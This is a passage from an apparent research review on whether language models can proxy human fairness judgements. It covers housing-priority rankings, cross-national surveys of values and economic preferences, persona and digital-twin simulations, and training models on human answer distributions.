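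The records were confidential, so the researchers ran two small models on their own computers: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households. An algorithm then ranked the households by simulating a walk that keeps moving towards those that won their comparisons. Households where the walk spends more time rank higher. The researchers ran the whole process twice for each model.

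The next table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Cells with two numbers show the first run, then the second.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
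| DeepSeek against the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's place in the queue therefore depended heavily on which run the agency used. Llama tended slightly to rank households lower when the official score ranked them higher. Correlations with a second official score, which measures medical frailty, were no better, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16. The answers that best explained each ranking were mostly different in the two runs, and questions that the household had left blank were often among the most influential.

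The comparison with caseworkers reflects less badly on the models, because the official scores also did poorly. Pokharel and colleagues measured how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive help. A ranking's score is the chance that it places a household that got such help above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.51 to 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Only 68 of the single adults received intensive help, and the margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap. Who gets housed also depends on what is vacant that week, which can't be predicted from a ranking of need.

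None of these benchmarks measures what the public considers fair. Official scores reflect policy, and caseworkers' decisions reflect both judgement and circumstance. A separate experiment comes closer to public opinion. It used ten pairs of households from an earlier study by Kube and colleagues, in which 458 online workers chose which household should get long-term housing and which should get emergency shelter. Some workers favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, while others favoured the one at lower risk, where the help seemed more likely to last.

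Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same pairs ten times each. When they saw only the households' details, the direction of their preference varied between pairs, much as people's had. When they saw only a prediction of each household's risk, each model applied one principle very consistently. GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk, and the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. So each model resembled one type of person, but together they didn't reproduce the human mix of types. The seven models' choices also conflicted with American homelessness policy, which prioritises the most vulnerable.

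The earlier study found that about a third of people switched towards the lower-risk household after making their own predictions. Asking the models to predict first had no comparable effect.

### Can a model rank people consistently?

Rankings can differ between runs for more than one reason, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separates contradictions within a run from differences between runs. In a contradiction, a model puts household A before B, B before C and C before A. No ranking can respect all three choices, so the order depends on how the algorithm resolves the contradiction.

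The study measures circles with a coefficient called ζ (zeta), which is 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. For a large group, ζ is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of trios that form a circle. If a judge decides every comparison by tossing a coin, *r* is 1/4, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circles, and ζ is about 0. If one trio in 20 forms a circle, ζ is about 0.8.

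A high ζ doesn't guarantee a repeatable ranking. A judge who shuffled the names at the start of each run and then answered every question by that order would never produce a circle, but the rankings from two runs would be unrelated.

The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the St. Louis households and on 500 emergency patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most repeatable rankings in all four, but also the most circles in three of them. An agency that checked only for circles would therefore pick Llama, while one that checked only repeatability would pick Qwen.

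The share of circular trios also stayed about the same as the number of people grew. Under a standard statistical model of comparisons, the share should shrink, because most pairs in a large group are far apart in need and easy to judge. The result suggests that these language models contradicted themselves even about people whose needs were very different.

Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking the model before any large ranking by having it compare every pair in a sample of 30, which takes only 435 comparisons. If the results contain many circles, more comparisons won't fix the judgements. If they contain few circles but the ranking still changes between runs, the agency should collect more comparisons.

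Larger models would probably be more consistent, and open models that an agency can run privately have improved a good deal since these were released. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model that ranked households alphabetically would pass both tests.

### Bias between recipients and mismatch with people

A perfectly consistent model can still be biased, and Pokharel and colleagues note that their checks would not reveal this. To test for bias, researchers usually change a candidate's gender or ethnicity, keep every other detail the same and see whether the decision changes.

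Whether a model is biased is a different question from whether it matches people. Suppose two applicants for a flat differ only in gender, and 60% of the public would choose the woman. A model that chose her 60% of the time would be an accurate proxy and would reproduce the public's bias. A model that chose her half the time would show no bias but would misstate public opinion by ten percentage points. The first model is the one needed to forecast reactions to a housing decision, while the second is preferable for making the decision. A swap test alone can't show which of the two a given model resembles, because it includes no human answers.

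The official scores raise the same problem. Researchers have documented racial bias in the VI-SPDAT, so a model that reproduced its rankings perfectly would reproduce that bias too. Low agreement with a biased benchmark doesn't prove fairness either, since the St. Louis rankings differed from the official one mainly because they were erratic.

There is less evidence on models' bias between recipients than on how they weigh age or drinking. The kidney cases above did not mention gender or ethnicity. Pokharel and colleagues cite work by Murray and colleagues on organ allocation, in which small changes to the input shifted outcomes between demographic groups. Dickerson and colleagues cite research showing that details such as socioeconomic status can alter a model's moral choices.

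Swap tests also need to present each pair of candidates in both orders. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A and changed nothing else, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference switched in 36% of the 14 cases and GPT-4o's in 7%. If a test always describes the woman first, a bias towards the first candidate will look like a preference for women.

Leaving out gender and ethnicity doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Hosseini and colleagues point out that access to good health information is unequal. The models blame patients much less when those patients had no access to it, so they are more lenient towards people from poorly informed communities, even when the prompt doesn't say who lives there. Some will see that leniency as a fair response to disadvantage and others as favouritism. A swap test wouldn't detect it, because the prompt never mentions the patient's group.

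## Cross-national comparisons and cultural narrowness

Most participants in the comparisons so far lived in North America or Western Europe. People in different countries respond very differently to luck and merit, so a model that represented Americans well could still misrepresent Egyptians or Indians. Researchers have looked for such errors mainly with international surveys of values and economic preferences.

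### Which humans?

*Which Humans?*, a 2023 working paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues, is a major source of the claim that language models answer like Westerners. They objected to comparing models with "humans" in general. To find out which humans a model resembled, they gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then used survey data from 94,278 people in 65 nations to calculate how closely GPT's average answers tracked each nation's averages across 262 survey variables.

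GPT's answers matched a nation's answers less closely the more that nation differed culturally from the United States (a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a published measure of that distance). They were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The match was also better in nations with higher incomes (a correlation of 0.85) and wider internet access (0.69). Largely the same nations are rich, well connected and culturally Western, so these correlations can't show which of the three matters most.

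The result concerns GPT's default answers. A model with Western defaults could still answer accurately as a Pakistani when a prompt asks it to. Asking for an "average person" is probably not enough to shift those defaults, though. When Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal traits, as Westerners tend to do, rather than family ties and social roles.

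### A virtual survey of 74 countries

A much larger study, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, tested whether prompts can overcome these defaults. It repeated the Global Preference Survey, which had measured six preferences in about 80,000 people in 76 countries, with simulated respondents. Three of the six bear on fairness:

- **Altruism** is willingness to give to good causes, including how much of an unexpected sum the person would donate.
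- **Positive reciprocity** is willingness to return favours, for example by giving a present to a stranger who helped.
- **Negative reciprocity** is willingness to punish unfair treatment at some cost, whether the victim is oneself or someone else.

The other three are patience, risk-taking and trust.

The researchers created a simulated counterpart for each real respondent, about 70,000 in 74 countries, and could compare each one with the real person. The prompt stated the respondent's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability in mathematics. It was usually in the local language, with sums of money in the local currency. They gave the model each question separately, so it couldn't see its earlier answers.

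The study's eight models include GPT-4o-mini twice, run once in local languages and once in English. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models' predictions agreed only slightly with individuals' real preferences. Within countries, 85% of the correlations between predicted and real preferences were positive, including 93% of those for altruism and 85% of those for negative reciprocity, but only half of those for trust. On average, a person whom a model placed one point higher on a preference scored only 0.09 points higher in the real survey. More than three quarters of that association disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, gender and mathematical ability. The predictions therefore contained little beyond average differences between such groups, which is unsurprising because the prompts contained little else about each person.

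The models also exaggerated some of these differences. In the real survey, women scored 0.10 points higher than men on altruism, after adjustment for age, mathematical ability and country. In seven of the eight sets of predictions, the gap was between 0.24 and 0.45.

### Why country averages can be worse

Averaging usually improves predictions, because errors about individuals cancel out. But errors that affect a whole country don't cancel. Suppose men and women in two countries, A and B, have the following average scores for altruism, and each group is the same size:

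| Group | Real score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Women in A | 7 | 6 |
| Men in A | 5 | 4 |
| Women in B | 6 | 7 |
| Men in B | 4 | 5 |

The model correctly predicts that women score higher than men in both countries, but it gets the order of the countries wrong. Across the four groups, the correlation between real and predicted scores is a respectable 0.6. But the real country averages are 6 for A and 5 for B, while the predicted averages are 5 and 6. Averaging over men and women removes the gender difference and leaves only the country difference, which the model got wrong.

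The results of the virtual survey were similar. The researchers checked whether each model got the direction of a group difference right, or correctly showed no clear difference. The models passed this test in 77% of cases for gender, age and mathematical ability, but in only 50% for cultural differences between countries and 33% for differences between more and less egalitarian cultures.

The models' country averages were often wrong, but a bigger simulated sample wouldn't have helped because the averages were already very precise. When the researchers randomly split each country's simulated respondents in two, the averages from the two halves had a reliability of 0.99, slightly higher than in the real survey.

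The researchers also checked whether economists would have reached their published conclusions using simulated data. The table shows how many of those findings each set of predictions reproduced.

| Model | Findings about individuals (of 18) | Findings about countries (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, local languages | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 13 |
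| GPT-4.1-mini | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 | 8 |

Overall, the models reproduced about two thirds of the findings about individuals and a fifth of those about countries. They did especially badly on willingness to punish unfairness, which the real survey had linked to four features of countries, including distance from the equator and armed conflict. Of the 32 possible matches (four links in each of eight sets of predictions), only one appeared. For distance from the equator, three of the eight sets showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction. Six of the eight did reproduce the finding that people are more altruistic in countries with stronger family ties.

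Using several models wouldn't necessarily reveal such mistakes. The models' estimates of demographic differences correlated at 0.82 with one another on average, and their estimates of cultural differences at 0.30, so some of their errors were shared.

### Richer countries, slightly better predictions

Predictions matched individuals better in countries with higher incomes and better digital infrastructure. The correlation between predicted and real preferences did not vary consistently with a country's population or number of internet users. This counts against the simplest explanation of cultural bias, that models do better on countries where more people are online, although the number of internet users is only a rough measure of how much useful text a country contributes.

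The models predicted individuals' preferences poorly everywhere, and only slightly better in rich countries. By the study's estimates, the correlation between predicted and real preferences was about 0.02 higher in a country ten times as rich.

The models' answers also varied too little. Within a country, the models produced on average a quarter as many distinct scores as people did, and only a tenth as many for altruism. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same altruism score. These ratios may be somewhat too low, because the original survey estimated some missing answers. Trust is the cleanest comparison, because it is measured by a single question with 11 possible answers. The most varied model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used about seven of them in a typical country.

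The models flattened differences in preferences more in richer countries, even though they predicted individuals there slightly better. A user who checked only the correlations would miss this problem, and the models would seem most reliable in the countries where it is worst. The loss of variety matters because preferences differ even more between individuals than between countries, as *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* reports from the original survey.

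A study of life satisfaction found similar strengths and weaknesses. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared six models with 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six correctly showed average satisfaction rising with income, though somewhat too steeply. They also greatly understated how much people's answers varied.

### Fare-dodging and tax cheating in many languages

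Many users write to a model in their own language without describing a population to it. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested whether language alone brings a model's moral judgements closer to local ones. The study used 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with a European survey, each asking how far an action can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

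The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Compared with the surveys, the model's answers showed smaller differences between WEIRD countries and the rest, but similar or slightly larger differences within each group.

Four of the questions, on claiming government benefits without entitlement, avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe, are fairly close to fairness because they concern people who take more than they are due or contribute less. GPT-4o-mini gave all four scores near the bottom of the scale for almost every country, indicating strong disapproval, whereas people in most countries were more tolerant. A transport authority that relied on this model would get nearly the same answer about fare-dodging for any country, and would usually underestimate how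 many residents excuse it.

This mistake doesn't match the division between WEIRD countries and the rest, because people in several non-WEIRD countries also condemn such behaviour strongly. The differences between the two groups narrowed mainly on questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Vicario and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people in non-WEIRD countries on those questions. Their overall result is therefore good evidence that a model can understate moral differences between countries, but weak evidence of a specifically Western bias about fairness.

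Language is also a poor way to identify a country. The surveys used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan, so the method gives all three the same model scores, even if people in the three countries hold different views.

### Asking about a named country

Atari's later work addressed the objection that *Which Humans?* had measured only models' default answers. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the moral views of people in 48 named countries and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. According to Dolan's account of the study for PsyPost, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the models were more accurate about Western societies and least accurate about the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

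Two of the survey's six moral concerns, equality and proportionality, roughly correspond to egalitarian and meritocratic ideas of fairness. In most countries, particularly less Western ones, the models underestimated how much people care about equality. A user who relied on them could therefore underestimate opposition to an unequal division, probably by more in Morocco than in Canada.

The main human sample was collected online, so it may be more educated and better connected than each country's population. Zewail and colleagues also collected answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, this time in local languages, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with further tests on models from Meta and Google, so the results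 don't show how current models would perform.

Good overall accuracy can hide errors about particular countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the most accurate model overall was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On one question, Iraqis answered almost unanimously while Americans were more divided, but the model predicted around 40% for both countries. Over the full set of questions, its simulated Iraqi answers were also closer to Americans' answers than real Iraqis' answers were.

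Some results are more favourable. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that Claude and Llama closely approximated how far people around the world misjudge others' willingness to contribute to climate action. The researchers varied how much information the models received, from a country's name alone to a fuller description, and swapped data between countries to see whether the models relied on the name or the data. Models can therefore predict some answers across countries, but this study tested beliefs about other people's support for a cause, not judgements about what is fair.

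### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

*LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, by González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, provides the most hopeful evidence on economic games. They simulated six small-scale societies in Africa and South America, partly because field experiments in such places are expensive and can disrupt people's lives. A program searched the web for descriptions of each society and selected the most relevant passages. A language model turned these into a cultural profile, and GPT-3.5 then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a representative member of that society. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to every split in steps of 10%, 100 times each.

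The profiles changed the answers. Without a profile, GPT-3.5 never agreed to give the other player nothing in the dictator game. It agreed 20% of the time when given the profile of the Machiguenga of Peru, who cooperate mainly within the family, and 3% of the time when given the profile of the Aché of Paraguay, who share meat equally among households.

It is less clear whether the answers became more accurate. Researchers have published dictator game results for only three of the six societies, and these don't follow the simulated pattern. González Bonorino and colleagues found more selfish behaviour in their simulated family-centred farmers, including the Tsimané of Bolivia. But the real Tsimané most often gave half, while the Hadza of Tanzania, hunter-gatherers with a strong ethic of sharing, most often gave between nothing and 10%.

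In the ultimatum game, the simulations matched field results better in one respect. The simulated Hadza rejected low offers more often than the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané did, and real Hadza also reject them unusually often. But the overall levels of offers and rejections were wrong. Most of the simulated societies most often offered 60%, more than is usual in the field. Simulated players also rejected many offers, whereas researchers recorded no rejections among the real Tsimané and Aché.

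González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the field results may be in the training text. They also note that their profiles rest mostly on accounts by Western outsiders, in sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. They propose simulating a society that nobody has yet studied and then running the field experiment, which would be a much stronger test. For now, their method may help researchers prepare an experiment, which is its main stated purpose, but researchers can't use it to learn how people in these societies divide money. It also can't show disagreement within a society, because all 100 answers come from one representative character.

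### Training text, language and later tuning

Several stages of a model's development could produce these errors. Pretraining text is the most obvious candidate because much of it comes from Western sources, and Atari and colleagues consider it the most likely cause. But *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a shortage of local text can't be the whole explanation. Farid, Lin and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases from the model's moral reasoning.

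Only about 3% of the model's English output matched training text word for word, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Where the researchers could identify the source, the matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer: 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. These matches don't prove that a document caused an answer, but they suggest that the model can draw on local text without adopting local judgements.

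Farid and colleagues compared the moral judgements of 13 open models with those people had made in six languages. The models scored 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. People had made their judgements in their own languages, so poor translation can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect harder questions or more disagreement among the people who answered them.

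The models' choices were also not consistently related to how much people in each language group valued fairness. The relationship was negative in English, positive in Spanish and not significant in the other four languages. Changing the language therefore changes the models' answers, but does not reliably bring them closer to those of the people who speak it.

English prompts may even work better. In the virtual survey, GPT-4o-mini reproduced seven findings about countries in English and only one in local languages. The two runs aren't directly comparable, though, because a programming error affected the local-language run. Whenever the model answered 0 to a question about itself, the program treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number.

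The effect of post-training is the hardest to establish. In Dolan's article, Atari suggests that developers' efforts to make chatbots inoffensive probably add to the distortion, because the people who rate answers often apply Western norms. That could explain why GPT-4o-mini condemned fare-dodging and tax cheating in nearly every language. But the same model was more tolerant of political violence than people were, and its answers on that subject varied more between countries. Training for harmlessness seems unlikely to produce that pattern. None of these studies tested the effect directly by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training.

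### The missing test on redistribution

No published study appears to have tested language models on the 60-country redistribution experiment by Almås and colleagues. This is the largest gap in the cross-national evidence, because that experiment measures fairness judgements directly, while the surveys above measure related attitudes.

A person who rarely gives to charity may still think that two workers should share a lottery prize equally, and someone who condemns tax cheating may believe that the tax itself should be higher or lower. The questions about equality and proportionality come closest to measuring how people would divide goods, but agreeing with a general principle is different from deciding how two workers should split 6 dollars. *Beyond WEIRD* compares human and simulated answers to policy questions outside the usual Western samples, but it covers sustainability, financial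 literacy and female participation rather than the division of goods.

We therefore can't infer from a model's errors on general values how well it would predict redistribution in a particular country. It might do better, because the experiment states exactly why one worker has more. It might also rely on the stereotype that only Westerners reward merit. Researchers could test this directly with the virtual survey's method, giving each spectator's simulated counterpart the same version of the decision and comparing the two sets of choices within and between countries. They would need to compare more than the published country averages, because a model may have learned those from its training text.

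## Attempts to make a model reproduce the spread of views

In the cross-national tests, models gave too few different answers even when the prompt described each real respondent's age, gender and country. Researchers use four main methods to recover the missing variety. They describe a demographic group in the prompt, give the model one person's interviews or past answers, ask it what percentage of people would give each answer, or train it on human answers. Most tests of these methods concern opinions in general, but a few use economic games or fair-division problems.

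### Demographic personas

In demographic persona prompting, the researcher asks the model to give one answer as a person with particular demographic traits, repeats this for many personas, and counts the answers.

Giving models personas can work well on average while losing much of the disagreement between people. *AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, found this using a factorial survey, in which people rate short descriptions that differ in a few details. The study isn't about fairness, as respondents rated how close each described family came to an ideal family. It compared 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States with models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, using personas built from real respondents. The models mostly got the direction and order of the effects right, giving higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher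 incomes. But their ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and differences between subgroups largely disappeared.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose two families differ only in income. Half of the respondents rate the poorer family 3 and the richer one 4, while the other half rate them 7 and 8. The averages are 5 and 6. A model that answers 5 and 6 for every persona reproduces both averages and the effect of income exactly, but none of the disagreement between respondents.

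In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built personas from the background details and values of 14,000 real respondents in 28 European countries, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 questions about general attitudes. A person's answer can be split into the typical answer for people with the same profile and that person's deviation from it. The profile accounted for only 19% of the variance in the real respondents' answers. The models' answers varied with the profile 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as people's did, and showed almost no individual deviation. Personas can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups and hide the differences within them.

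The correlations fit this account. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical human answer for the profile, but at only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. A real person's answer correlated at 0.44 with the typical one. If Gemini's answers carried no information about a person beyond the typical answer, their correlation with that person's answer should be about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, which is close to the observed 0.28. Asking the same persona again does little to reproduce the spread of views, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human remainder.

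A model given a persona can also get a group's typical view wrong. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that models tend to describe a group as outsiders see it. People seldom state their own identity when they write, so much of the text that links a group to an opinion comes from people outside the group. They compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities and found both this misportrayal and flattening. If the same holds for fairness, a simulated benefit claimant might express what other people think claimants consider fair.

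### Copies of individual respondents

A more ambitious method is to give the model a long record of one person and have it predict that person's answers to new questions. Companies sell these simulated people as "digital twins".

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had GPT-4.1 imitate individual people using their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They compared these copies' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies, which had 164 outcomes and covered subjects from privacy to perceptions of fairness. The average correlation between a copy's answers and the person's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas containing only demographic details. The copies' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

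The extra information did not bring the predictions noticeably closer to people's actual answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.748 for the full copies, 0.746 for demographic personas and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation could still improve because it measures whether people who gave higher answers also got higher predictions. Suppose two people with the same background answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predicting 3 for both misses each answer by one point. Predicting 3 and 5 also misses each by one point, but it puts the two people in the right order.

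Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played five roles for real money in economic games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often each kind of AI copy of a participant matched that person's answers in the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and how far its choices in the games were from that person's on a scale from 0 to 1.

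| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Most common survey answer, or average choice in games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On opinions, demographic personas did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, but interviews and past answers helped a great deal. They also restored some of the variety, raising the standard deviation of the copies' answers from 70% to 87% of the human figure. Much shorter interviews might be enough, since removing 80% of the transcript lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

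In the games, however, the extra information did not make the copies more accurate, and no copy did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A copy might therefore predict what someone says about redistribution but predict poorly what they would give up for it.

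The two studies disagree about how useful copies are for predicting opinions. The newer model may explain part of the gap, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without getting better results overall. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey, partly from other answers to the same survey, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions came from new experiments. A housing agency with a new allocation rule would be closer to the situation Peng and colleagues studied.

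*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that personas performed worse as questions became more divisive and as respondents' patterns of answers became more unusual. This is a serious weakness in a proxy for fairness judgements, because a minority's objections are often what the user most needs to know about.

### Asking for percentages

A researcher can describe a population and ask the model what percentage would give each answer, instead of simulating people one at a time. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a four-option question about trust in vaccines, for which a model returns 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%.

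Asking a model what percentage of people hold each view gets its estimate directly, which avoids a problem with simulating individuals. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of people would call a rule fair. If it simulates 100 people and gives the more likely answer for each, all 100 will call the rule fair.

Stated percentages have usually been more accurate than simulated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o and 100 questions from an American opinion survey. The simulated answers were no more accurate with personas drawn from the real people who had answered each question than with generic personas. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated percentages did better across nine tasks, some of which involved behaviour in games.

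*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the probabilities a model assigns internally to each answer are usually concentrated on a few answers, much more than human opinion is. Reading these probabilities directly might seem simpler, but it would usually understate the spread of views.

Asking a model for percentages can produce errors even when it is given detailed personas. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for the polling firm Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) gave GPT-5.4 profiles of 1,000 simulated Americans and asked how likely each was to choose each answer to 16 political questions. The average error was 6.6 percentage points. It was about 2 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but 12.8 on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Using 5,000 simulated people instead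 of 500 made almost no difference.

Errors within the parties were larger, at 10 to 14 points, because the model put each party's supporters too close to an even split. It therefore overstated disagreement within each party, the opposite of flattening. Some of these errors cancelled out in the national totals, so anyone who looked only at those totals would have missed most of the problem.

The method also needs a fixed list of answers. This is easy to supply when the question is whether a share is acceptable, but one of the problems that Herreiner and Puppe gave to students in Bonn has 256 possible divisions. A researcher would have to choose a shortlist first, and Hosseini and Khanna's experiments with menus showed that a shortlist can change which division a model chooses.

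### Training on human answers

Researchers can train a model on questions paired with human answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more likely. Han and colleagues did this with the pirate problems, training Phi-4 and Gemma-3 on 1,190 human answers and testing them on 310 answers to other questions. The table shows the percentage of human answers that each model matched before and after training, and the percentage it would match by always giving the most common human answer to each question.

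| Version of the task | Phi-4 | Gemma-3 | Most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share only | 56 → 79 | 33 → 71 | 89 |
| All bundles | 27 → 80 | 80 → 80 | 85 |
| All bundles, with a swap | 81 → 88 | 70 → 16 | 88 |
| All bundles and others' values | 6 → 64 | 38 → 64 | 79 |
| All bundles and others' values, with a swap | 61 → 54 | 58 → 18 | 66 |
| All versions | 46 → 73 | 56 → 50 | 81 |

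Phi-4's large apparent improvement is misleading. When shown all the bundles and asked whether its share was acceptable, it mostly answered "no" before training and always answered "yes" afterwards. It had copied the most common human answer without learning which shares people reject. Gemma reached exactly the same scores on those questions, so it probably did the same. On the swap questions, its accuracy fell by 54 and 40 percentage points.

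Rewarding a model for a single correct answer pushes it towards always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of people accept a share and the model earns a point for each person it matches, it scores highest by always answering "yes".

The logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining doesn't have this flaw, because it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Han and colleagues used a standard training method with this kind of penalty, so in principle their models could have learned the right split. But they had only about four answers per question. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from four people has a standard error of 24 percentage points, so a model can learn that "yes" is common overall much more easily than it can learn how opinion divides on each question. They also ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its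 most likely answer, so even a perfectly learned 60/40 split would look like unanimity.

Researchers can instead train a model to match the whole distribution of answers. They give the model a question and a description of a group, and penalize any gap between the model's probabilities and the shares of the group that chose each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,362 opinion questions and about 70,000 combinations of a question and a group. Training reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46% compared with other methods, and it also worked well on surveys and groups not in the training data. The questions covered public opinion in general, but the same method could work for fairness judgements if researchers collected enough answers to each question. With 100 answers instead of four, the standard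 error in the example falls to about 5 points.

Open-ended answers are harder to learn than multiple-choice ones. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes this point by comparing an opinion survey with at most five options per question to *Family Feud*, a game show where people give short answers in their own words. Asking how a family should divide an estate is probably closer to *Family Feud*.

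More information about each person doesn't guarantee varied predictions either. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews and answers, it matched 75.2% of people's survey answers, more than any of their untrained copies. It also had the lowest average error in the games, 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

### Agents with stated preferences

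With a demographic persona, the model has to infer what a person cares about. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) instead stated this in the prompt, giving each GPT-4o agent three scores from 1 to 10 for the importance of the total payoff, the agent's own payoff and equality between the players.

An automatic search tried 20 sets of three agents and kept the set whose choices came closest to people's in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. Manning and Horton then tested these agents, unchanged, on 20 two-stage games from the same experiments and on eight new three-player games, which 494 people played for money. For comparison, they ran the same search with control agents, which had scores for love of the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim.

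The next table gives the average gap between the share of agents and the share of people who chose an option, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Games | No persona | Preference agents | Control agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 | no improvement |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | almost no improvement |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | slight improvement |
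| Eight new three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The control agents matter because a long enough search can often find a prompt that fits the data by accident. With the control prompts, the search failed even on the games used for fitting, since a prompt about being fond of taxidermy doesn't change how GPT-4o divides money. The content of the preference prompts therefore mattered to the fit.

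A mixture of agents can match human choices in one game without predicting them well in others. In a separate game where players request sums of money, Manning and Horton told each agent always to pick a particular number. The right mixture of these agents reproduced the human choices perfectly, but it mostly did no better than the unprompted model when the rules changed.

The preference agents' results look less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that half of the people would choose each option. In the two-stage games, that forecast has an average error of about 0.21 for the first player and 0.27 for the second. The agents did slightly better than this for the first player and clearly better for the second, while GPT-4o without a persona did worse for both. In the new games, which can't have been in the training text, people divided fairly evenly in all but one, so the same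 forecast might have done about as well as the agents.

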